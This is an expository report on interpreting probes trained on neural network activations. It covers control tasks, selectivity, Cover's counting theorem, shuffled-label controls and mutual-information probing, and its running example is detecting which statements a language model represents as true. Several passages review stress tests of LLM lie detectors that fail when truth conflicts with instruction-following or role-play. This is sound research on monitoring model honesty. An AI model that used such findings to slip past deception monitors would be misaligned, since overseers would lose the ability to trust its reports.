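# Control tasks, selectivity and description length for probes trained with and without labels

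## What a probe measures and how it can mislead

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of an input from the internal state of a neural network, which stays frozen while the probe learns. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network has computed about its input, such as which words are nouns or whether a sentence is true. A probe's score is hard to interpret because the probe can learn to compute part of the answer itself. The first careful work on this problem concerned grammar, where labelled examples are plentiful. The problem now also affects probes, some trained without labels, that are meant to identify which statements a language model represents as true.

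*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the internals of two image-recognition networks. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used the technique to predict, from a language model's internal state, whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true. That task is the running example below.

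### Activations, probes and labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors, moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. The vectors that a layer produces for an input are called the model's activations at that layer, or its representation of the input. Truth probes often use the vector at the last token of the statement, because it can draw on the whole statement. This report writes $h$ for that vector and $d$ for the number of its entries. In Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, $d$ is 4,096.

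A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results to a constant $b$ (the bias), and squashes the total into a probability with the function $\sigma$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe predicts "true" when $p$ exceeds one half. Its weights define a flat boundary in the space of activations, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. A multilayer probe adds at least one intermediate step, in which it computes several weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero before combining them, so its boundary can bend.

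To train either kind, researchers need reference labels, the answers that they take as correct. They adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a statement with label $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false) is

$$-\left[\,y \log_2 p + (1-y)\log_2(1-p)\,\right]$$

When a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to a statement being true, the code length for its label is 0.15 bits if the statement is true and 3.3 bits if it is false. Assigning 0.5 to every statement gives a code length of exactly one bit per statement.

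Researchers then score the probe on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. The truth probes in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for instance, were trained on 80% of the statements and tested on the other 20%. Scores can be high. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier by Bürger and colleagues, after some preprocessing, reached 94% on test statements using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

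A credence probe instead aims to recover the model's own credence, meaning its degree of belief in a statement expressed as a probability, even when the model's output is false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a way to elicit credences from people with money. A person announces a credence $x$ and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the statement proves true and $1-x^2$ if it proves false, so the expected payment is highest when $x$ is the person's real credence. A language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it, so they propose looking inside the model instead. Reference labels don't solve the problem, because they record what people believe, and a probe trained on them learns to predict people's verdicts. Where the model and the labellers disagree, the label is wrong for this purpose, and nobody has the right one because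 the model's beliefs are what the probe is meant to measure. These are also the cases that matter most. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worry about models that reproduce human errors and about falsehoods that human raters cannot detect, so their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe on logical consistency alone.

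Researchers who use labels often avoid the conflict by selecting their data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, hold that a probe should detect a property of the model rather than factual accuracy, so they keep only items that the model answers correctly when asked directly. On those items, the labels match the model's apparent beliefs. The filter works where the model's answers are already a good guide to its beliefs, but it provides no labels for other cases.

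### Three explanations of a high score

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probing score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network and the data behind it. Suppose, then, that a truth probe gets 94% of held-out statements right. There are at least three explanations:

1. The activations carry the property in usable form, and the probe reads it off.
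2. The probe learned the mapping from statements to answers itself, using activations that do little more than identify the statement.
3. The probe reads another real feature of the activations, one that goes with the labels in this dataset.

More than one of these can hold at once, and a single score does not separate them.

Activations may carry truth because it helps a network predict text. In the toy world of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), each training text makes two claims that tend to be true or false together. A network that infers whether the first claim is true can better predict the second, so ordinary next-word training favors representing truth. "Usable form" here means only that a simple readout can recover the property, not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that activations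 can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Belinkov cites experiments in which removing a well-decoded property from the activations did not necessarily reduce the network's performance much.

The worry that the probe itself learns the task comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They observe that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough labelled examples. Even a vector that only spelled out the words "Paris is in France" would be sufficient, given enough labelled geography examples. Probes can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. According to Belinkov, several studies trained probes on networks with randomized weights and could still decode a significant amount of information.

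In a less extreme case, which is harder to spot, a probe combines features that the network records separately. Suppose the activations record whether the underlying fact holds and, separately, whether the statement contains the word "not". A statement is true when exactly one of these features is present, so "Paris is not in France" is false because both are. No linear probe can compute this from the two features, but a multilayer probe can, and it would then classify negated statements correctly although the network had never computed whether they were true. Hewitt and Liang suspected something similar in their grammar experiments. Their multilayer probe tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the reference label is singular. They hypothesized that the probe had combined separate signs of plurality and of a proper name. The linear probe made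 this error much less often. Barez and colleagues therefore advise caution whenever a multilayer probe succeeds where a linear one fails.

A simple probe can still detect the wrong feature. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* notes that truth in ordinary text correlates with style, topic and phrase frequency. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes trained on one set of statements failed on simple variations such as negations. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the probes may have found features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

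The best current evidence comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which uses test sets where truth conflicts with something else the probe may be tracking. In one, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the likelier continuation. In another, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer outranks a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). A linear probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.98 on the likelihood test and 0.07 on the brackets test. It was therefore not simply tracking likelihood, but it almost always ranked false answers that followed the instruction above true answers that broke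 it. The probe had been trained on bare statements outside any conversation, and retraining it in chat format raised its brackets score only to 0.11.

A linear probe could nevertheless recover truth from the same model's activations. It reached 1.00 on both tests when von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the model was instructed to give the wrong answer. The earlier training data had not separated truth from obedience. Even a probe that does well on every test for a known stand-in can still fail elsewhere. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, one probe came close to perfect on all of the stand-in tests but scored 0.17 when true and false answers both appeared in a conversation where the model had been told to play a role such as a flat-earther.

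### Capacity and the counting result

How much a probe can learn by itself depends on its capacity, the number of different labellings of the same data that its family can fit. Thomas Cover published an exact count for linear probes in 1965, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives it in a page.

Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. There are $2^n$ ways to label them true or false. Assume that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane. Now add one more point. Some separable labellings of the old points allow a boundary that runs exactly through the new one. Nudging that boundary to either side gives the new point either label, so each such labelling counts twice. The others count once. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so if $L(n,d)$ is the number of labellings that a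 linear probe with a bias can fit,

$$L(n+1,d) = L(n,d) + L(n,d-1)$$

and the solution is

$$L(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

When $n$ is at most $d+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^n$, so a linear probe can fit every labelling. In a plane, it can separate three points in all 8 ways. With four points it can fit only 14 of the 16 labellings, and if the points are the corners of a square, the two it cannot fit are those that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different ones. This is the negation example again, with the fact and "not" as the two axes. Beyond $d+1$ points, the share of labellings that a linear probe can fit declines, and it is exactly one half at $2(d+1)$ points.

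For activations with 4,096 entries, the limit is 4,097 points, about four times the size of a dataset of 1,000 statements. A linear probe can therefore fit all $2^{1000}$ labellings of that dataset. Even if coin tosses decided which statements were labelled "true" and which "false", some weights would get every statement right. Scaling those weights up pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and the training loss towards zero. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence about truth in the activations. Even with 8,194 statements, the probe could fit half of all labellings.

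Real activations tend to bunch along fewer directions than they have entries, which can lower the count. Researchers can also cut capacity on purpose. If they first compress the activations to 128 numbers, the limit falls to 129 points, and a linear probe can fit practically none of the possible labellings of 1,000 statements. Multilayer probes have more capacity than linear ones, since even two hidden units are enough to imitate any linear probe.

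### What held-out data rule out

The obvious remedy is to score the probe on held-out statements. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 statements are used for training and 200 for testing. The counting result still applies when any one test statement is added to the 800, because 801 points is far fewer than 4,097. Some boundaries that fit all 800 training statements therefore classify the added statement as true, and others classify it as false. The training procedure and the arrangement of the activations determine which boundary the probe learns. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, accuracy on 200 balanced test statements would be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A score of 94% means that the probe has found some regularity that also holds for the test statements.

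Testing a probe on held-out data exposes rote memorization of individual examples. *To See or To Please* (2026) took 1,000 activations from each of three models that process images and text, compressed them to 128 dimensions and randomly labelled half of them 0 and half 1. Probes trained on these labels averaged 48 to 49% accuracy on held-out data and never passed 53% at any layer, whereas the same kind of probe peaked at 99% or more when trained to distinguish two real input conditions.

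A drop to chance after shuffling the training labels doesn't show which property a probe reads. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the training labels of a probe for correct medical answers, and the probe's AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.49. The paper inferred that the probe reads correctness and not spurious structure. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to correctness and also to everything that goes with it, such as the length of an answer or a familiar phrase. A probe that relied entirely on one of those would have dropped to chance too.

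Any held-out set from the same source as the training data has the same gap, because features that correlated with the labels in training still correlate with them in the test. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a partial safeguard, a classifier that uses only short runs of letters from the text and no activations. If this classifier does as well as the probe, wording alone could explain the probe's score. But it could easily miss other properties that correlate with the labels, such as obedience to an instruction.

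Testing on held-out data also can't rule out that the probe itself learned the mapping, if what it learned applies to the test data. Statements in a dataset share parts. If "Tokyo is in Japan" is in the training set and "Tokyo is in Poland" is in the test set, a probe that can identify the names can use what it learned from the first statement to classify the second. The overlap is far greater for words, since most words in a test text also appear in training. Hewitt and Liang relied on this overlap when they designed tasks with random answers that a probe could still get right on held-out text.

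## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how well a probe can memorize by giving it a second task that it can solve only by memorizing. This control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but the correct answers are random. A probe that does almost as well on the control task as on the real one can memorize arbitrary answers for words. It could have learned the real task the same way, so its score on that task is weak evidence about what the network has computed.

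### One random tag for each word

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe gets the vector for one word in a sentence and must choose one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adverb". Hewitt and Liang build the control by drawing one random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, whatever its role in the sentence. In the invented example below, "run" is first a verb and then a noun, but its control tag stays the same.

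| | The | dogs | run | The | run | ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun | verb |
| Control tag | verb | adverb | adjective | verb | adjective | noun |

If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for word type $v$, the control label of the $i$-th word $x_i$ is $y_i = C(x_i)$. The draws follow the frequencies of the real tags, so the control and real tasks have a similar mix of labels.

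Because the tags are random, no network can have learned them before the probe came along. Because they are consistent, the probe can learn them. It has to recognize each word from its vector and store a separate answer for it. Once it has stored "adjective" for "run", it will also be right about "run" in sentences that it has never seen. Held-out text therefore does not expose a probe that has memorized words. Only words missing from the training text defeat it. If a share $r$ of the words in the test text also occur in training, and guessing is right with probability $c$, a perfect memorizer can expect an accuracy of

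$$r + (1-r)\,c$$

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The blog post that accompanied the paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, uses a toy example to explain why memorized words matter for real grammar. Suppose a language has three parts of speech, but a network's activations distinguish only two groups of words. If the activations also identify each word, a probe can learn from the labels which words belong to the third part of speech. The probe would then score highly even though the network never made the distinction. A probe can memorize many English words this way because they nearly always have the same part of speech.

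Cover's count gives the number of labellings that a linear probe could fit with some setting of its weights. A control task measures how much of that capacity a given training procedure turns into correct answers on new text.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that reads each sentence in both directions and was trained on 5.5 billion words. They used activations from its first contextual layer, the first to combine each word with its neighbours. They took labelled sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-made grammatical annotations, and trained the probes on 39,832 of them. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out sentences for a linear probe and a multilayer probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

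| Probe | Restraint | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | none | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Without restraints, the linear and multilayer probes differed in accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones. Someone looking only at the real task would have judged them equivalent or preferred the multilayer probe. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal, getting 71.2% of the random tags right with 45 to choose from.

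The last row is perhaps the strongest evidence in the paper. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy by 12.2 points but accuracy on real tags by only 0.1, so the larger probe had much more capacity than the real task required. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10, which forces it to compress the activations to ten numbers before choosing a tag, had a similar but smaller effect.

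Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It made the linear probe somewhat more selective and the multilayer probe slightly less so. Stopping training early also made little difference to tagging. Researchers often restrain a probe until its training and test accuracy agree, but this doesn't rule out memorization here, because a memorized tag is as useful on test text as on training text.

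Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did help at the right strength, though Hewitt and Liang found no simple rule for choosing it. Training on only 4,000 or 400 sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the grammar than to memorize the vocabulary. Part of that gain is automatic, however, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers $r$ and with it the highest control accuracy any probe can reach.

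Their second task was dependency edge prediction, where the probe finds each word's grammatical parent. In "The dogs run", for example, the parent of "The" is "dogs". Sentences vary in length, so a random position would not work as a control label. The control task instead assigns each word type one of three rules at random: pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's prose gives 16.7, which its table lists for the version with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, so it did better on the random rules than on the grammar. With two hidden layers, the scores were 93.9 and 92.0.

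These selectivities cannot be compared with those for tagging, because choosing among three rules is a different problem from choosing among 45 tags. After Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity, the probe with two hidden layers was still the most accurate on real edges. It scored 92.8, against 91.0 for the bilinear probe and 90.5 for the probe with one hidden layer. They took this as a sign that the activations contain some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized its answers.

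### How selectivity reverses a ranking of layers

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe tags parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2) than from its second (96.6), but that its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify each word and use that as a clue. The first layer's higher accuracy, which earlier studies had also found, therefore may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

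Selectivity can reveal an effect of training that accuracy misses. In one comparison, ELMo's basic word vectors, which do not depend on context, were fed through contextual layers with random weights. A multilayer probe reached 97.1% accuracy on real tags with this untrained network and 97.0% with ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 1.6 with the untrained network and 8.8 with the second layer. The probe on the second layer therefore had less opportunity to rely on word identity and must have relied more on something that ELMo had learned.

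The reversal did not extend to every probe. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe was more accurate and slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2). Selectivity also does not settle which layer represents parts of speech better. According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, the tagging result is consistent with the word-identity explanation but does not confirm it, and "merely reopens the question". That seems right, because the control measures how easily a probe could use word identity, not how much it did on the real task.

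### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control accuracy does not measure the probe alone, although the case for control tasks assumes that only the probe can have learned the random answers.

One study compared ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method appends the word being tagged to the sentence, puts a sequence of trained vectors in front, and picks the tag that the language model gives the highest probability. The study tested all the methods on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and on a copy of it with random weights.

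| Method | Real tags, GPT-2 | Control tags, GPT-2 | Selectivity, GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Control tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods. Yet on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while the two probes learn a fair amount by themselves. These results conflict because control accuracy depended on the trained activations. The last column shows that it fell for every method when the network's weights were random.

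This is a fair objection to reading selectivity as a property of the probe, but Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison already relied on the same fact. To solve a control task, a probe must identify the word and store an answer for it, and the activations determine how easy the word is to identify. This also explains an apparent contradiction between the two papers. In the ELMo experiment, the untrained network made the control task easier. The linear probe's control-task accuracy (its accuracy on the real task minus its selectivity) was 75.7% on that network, against 71.2% on ELMo's first layer. The untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues had randomized all of GPT-2, which probably made words harder to recognize.

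Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing different probes on the same activations and data. Even then, prompting is hard to compare with other probes, because the trained vectors in front of the sentence change the activations. A selectivity value from one study is a poor threshold for another. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained a multilayer probe on the language model RoBERTa and got 96% on real tags and 63% on control tags. They judged the resulting selectivity of 33 to be in line with accepted probes. It is seven times the value for the unrestrained multilayer probe on ELMo, but they used a different network, a different corpus and 17 tags instead of 45, and they stopped training on the control task after as many steps as the real task had taken.

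Besides memorizing, a flexible probe can combine features, as in the negation example. Two hidden units are enough for that, and a probe so small would be poor at storing thousands of arbitrary answers, so it would look highly selective while still computing something that the network had not. A probe that reads a correlated feature, such as obedience to an instruction, can also look selective, because that feature doesn't help with random labels. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong in both cases.

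*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike natural language. Another problem is that accuracy doesn't show how much effort a probe needed, while code lengths on the same tasks can. Researchers still use the word-level control in its original form, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), where each distinct word gets a random part of speech.

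### Why whole statements are harder

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. Sentences rarely recur, which makes this difficult. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) took a step from words toward sentences with a task about pairs of words, giving each pair of word types its own random label. There are more pairs than words, so the probe has more to memorize, and the paper describes this control as harder than its word-level one.

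Truth is a property of a whole statement, so the most direct adaptation of the control task gives each statement its own random label. A statement such as "Paris is in France" normally appears only once in a dataset, so no test statement occurs in training, $r$ is zero, and the formula for a perfect memorizer reduces to $c$. With two equally common labels, every probe has an expected accuracy of 50% on held-out statements, regardless of its size.

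If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new random tag for each occurrence of a word, both of their probes would have scored at chance on the control. Selectivity would then have equaled accuracy on the real task minus a constant, and it would have ranked the probes exactly as accuracy does. The multilayer probe would have been 0.1 points more selective instead of 21.5 points less. Hewitt and Liang stress that their randomness applies to word types, not to individual examples.

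Random labels for individual examples can measure memorization if researchers look at accuracy on the training data instead. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives each training image a fixed random label and uses the accuracy of predicting these labels to gauge memorization. When the study reshuffled the labels on every pass through the data as a check, accuracy stayed at about chance, and the labels could no longer serve as a gauge. For truth probes, though, training accuracy tends to fail as a gauge because it is too high. Even a linear probe can fit any labelling of 1,000 statements, so both it and a multilayer probe could reach 100%.

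### What shuffled labels test

Many recent studies nevertheless shuffle labels across examples and score the probe on held-out data, often citing Hewitt and Liang. This may be partly because summaries of control tasks omit the rule that a recurring word keeps its label. Barez and colleagues, for instance, describe a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained linear probes to tell whether a set of retrieved documents answers a question, lacks the answer or contains conflicting ones. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 language models. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.332, close to the one third expected from guessing. They conclude that the probe depends on meaningful labels and is not "simply separating arbitrary classes". But even a probe that could separate any classes in its training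 data would score about one third on new questions after training on shuffled labels.

When Huq and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a higher-capacity multilayer one, validation accuracy for OLMo-2-1B rose from 0.73 to as much as 0.83. They suggest that the information in smaller models may be harder to separate with a linear boundary. The multilayer probe might instead have worked out part of the answer itself. Shuffling the labels cannot distinguish these explanations, because both probes would then score about one third. Their classifier that used only the words of the questions and documents is more informative. It scored 0.356, so simple word counts do not explain the probes' success.

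Other studies draw similar conclusions from similar numbers:

- *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) shuffled its labels ten times, got AUROC values within 0.05 of 0.50, and took this to show that its signal is not a product of overfitting.
- *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) inferred from a drop in performance that its probes were "not just memorising the training set".
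- *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between examples and called the comparison selectivity. Control accuracy stayed at the level that guessing from position alone would give, for example 0.242 on a bracket-matching task where real probes reached 1.000.

In all of these cases, the score on real labels shows that the probe found a regularity that carries over to new examples. The shuffled score adds an empirical estimate of chance performance, which is useful when the classes are unbalanced or the test set is small. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), for example, compares some of its accuracies with the 95th percentile of 200 shuffled runs rather than with 0.5. It doesn't use shuffling to deal with memorization by the probe. A probe trained to distinguish one memorized text from one control text was always 100% accurate and had merely learned the words, so the study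 tests each probe on a text left out of its training.

A shuffled control can also catch leakage, where information about the test set gets into training. If a statement appears in both sets with the same random label, a probe that memorizes it will score above chance and reveal the overlap. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, however, permutes only the training labels and keeps the real ones for testing, so a duplicated statement would have unrelated labels in the two sets and the overlap would go unnoticed. That paper claims only that the control tests whether performance depends on the match between labels and activations, and not just on label balance or the fitting procedure. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which probes for attempts to extract confidential instructions from a model, goes further and takes control AUROC values between about 0.50 and 0.52 as confirmation that neither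 memorized samples nor a contaminated evaluation explains its results. The control could rule out only the kinds of contamination that survive the shuffle, and it does not rule out memorization.

Some researchers conclude that they need no control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes language models for the number of characters in a word, using training and test sets that share no words. A probe that had only memorized words would then be at chance on the real task as well. This argument rules out memorized words, but the probe could still have computed the count itself from other features in the activations.

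### Random labels for something that recurs

To measure memorization on held-out data, a control needs some unit that appears in both training and test examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a token's position within a model's written reasoning as this unit. They inserted the activations at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted this label for new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 sets of questions.

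Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating an activation's position. The first control gives each position a random label that stays the same across all questions in a set. A probe that recognizes the position and remembers its label can succeed on new questions, just as a probe that recognizes "run" can succeed on new sentences. The control probes reached an average AUROC of 0.62 on Llama and 0.60 on Qwen, clearly above chance, which left selectivities of 0.22 and 0.20. One probe, Qwen's on causal judgement questions, failed the test, with an AUROC of only 0.52 and a selectivity of −0.02.

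In a second control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position kept its true success rate, but which questions succeeded there became random. Control AUROC was 0.55 and 0.53, so the success rate of each position accounts for little of the real score. Both controls deal only with position and do not measure how well a probe can memorize the content of a question. The researchers address memorization by testing the probe on questions it has not seen.

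The same principle suggests a control for truth probes. Researchers could write each claim in several ways, such as "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Japan is the country where Tokyo lies", and assign one random label to each pair of city and country. They would train the probe on some wordings and test it on the others. A probe that can recognize the pair and store an arbitrary answer would do well, so the control would again reveal differences in capacity. A simpler version would give each city one random label and measure how easily a probe associates an arbitrary answer with a name. Both controls follow from Hewitt and Liang's definition, but no study appears to have tried either on truth probes. They would apply only to probes that learn from labels, since a consistency-trained probe has no labels to randomize.

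## Probing as an estimate of mutual information

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Tiago Pimentel and five colleagues, argues that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. A probe's only input is the activations, so if it predicts a property on new examples, the information it used must have been in them. Learning the task just means learning how to extract that information, and on this view a weak probe measures it poorly. The paper therefore rejects as a false dichotomy the assumption behind control tasks, that "the probe learned the task" and "the activations encode the property" are rival explanations of a high score.

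### Entropy and the lower bound

Let $T$ be the property, such as truth or part of speech, and $R$ the activations. The entropy of $T$ measures in bits how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the activations:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

If half the statements in a dataset are true, the entropy of truth is 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the activations and knows the true probability of each label given them. Mutual information is the difference:

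$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

If the activations settle whether each statement is true, they carry 1 bit about truth. If they are unrelated to truth, they carry none.

Nobody knows the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$, but a probe supplies approximations $q(t \mid r)$. Its expected cross-entropy loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$, exceeds the conditional entropy by

$$H_q(T \mid R) - H(T \mid R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\right]$$

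The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of $\log_2 (q/p)$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, and that average is at most 1 because the probe's probabilities sum to 1. Therefore

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Suppose a linear probe on a balanced dataset always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its loss averages 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about truth. If a multilayer probe gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, its loss is 0.29 bits and the bound rises to 0.71. Both bounds hold for the same activations, because the derivation doesn't depend on the size of the probe, and the second is closer to the real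 value.

The bound applies to the expected loss on new data. On training data, a linear probe that had fitted coin-toss labels would appear to find 1 bit of information where there is none. On new statements, its expected loss would be at least 1 bit, and more if it was overconfident. Extra capacity therefore can't inflate the estimate in expectation. This is the strongest argument for complex probes, and it also covers probes that memorize words. Such a probe can tag "dogs" correctly in a new sentence only because the activations identify the word, and the word is strong evidence of its part of speech.

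### Why activations hold no more information than the text

The same definition has an awkward consequence. According to the data-processing inequality, no function $f$ can increase the information that its input carries:

$$I(T;f(X)) \le I(T;X)$$

Anyone who has $X$ can compute $f(X)$, so $f(X)$ tells them nothing that they couldn't already work out. A network computes its activations from the text $S$, so the activations hold no more information about any property than the text does. If different texts always produce different activations, someone could in principle also work back from the activations to the text, and the inequality holds in both directions:

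$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$$

The activations and the text then carry exactly the same amount of information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* assumes that different texts never share activations, because a countable set of sentences is very unlikely to collide in a continuous space. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-2 and Llama. If the initial weights are drawn at random and the model is trained for any finite number of ordinary steps, two different prompts have different vectors at the last token with probability one. The researchers also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. The theorem treats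 activations as exact real numbers, so heavy rounding could still cause collisions.

This is a serious problem for truth probes. Given the facts of geography, the words of a statement determine whether it is true, so the activations of any network that preserves the text contain the full bit of information about its truth. That includes a network with random weights, because the theorem also holds before training. Pimentel et al. accept the equivalent conclusion for grammar and call the search for syntax in activations "nonsensical" under their definition.

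### Control functions and gain

They therefore turn to comparisons. A control function $c$ removes something from the activations. Their main examples map a word's vector back to the word itself and then to a fixed vector for that word, which discards the context. The gain is the information lost in the process:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The data-processing inequality guarantees that the gain is never negative. To estimate it, researchers train one probe on the activations and another on the fixed word vectors, then subtract the activation probe's loss from the word-vector probe's loss. Each loss is an upper bound on a conditional entropy, so the estimate can be too high, too low, or even negative.

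With perfect probes, the gain would be the information that the rest of the sentence provides about the label once the word is known. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love", and only the context shows which. The amount of this information depends on English, so the gain would be the same for every network that preserves the text.

The paper prefers control functions to control tasks partly because control functions keep the real labels, while control tasks give each word a fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity of words such as "love". But a task doesn't need to resemble language to measure how easily a probe stores arbitrary answers. The paper also questions whether memorization should count against a probe, since people learn much of their language by memorizing words. That objection overlooks whether the network or the probe did the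 memorizing, which Hewitt and Liang wanted to find out.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction by rearranging the terms of the bound:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

A low loss can come from activations that carry a lot of information or from a probe that approximates the true probabilities well. If every layer preserves the text, $I(T;R)$ is the same for all of them, and any difference in loss between layers comes from the KL term. Comparisons between layers then measure how much of the information that every layer contains can be extracted by a particular probe trained on a particular dataset.

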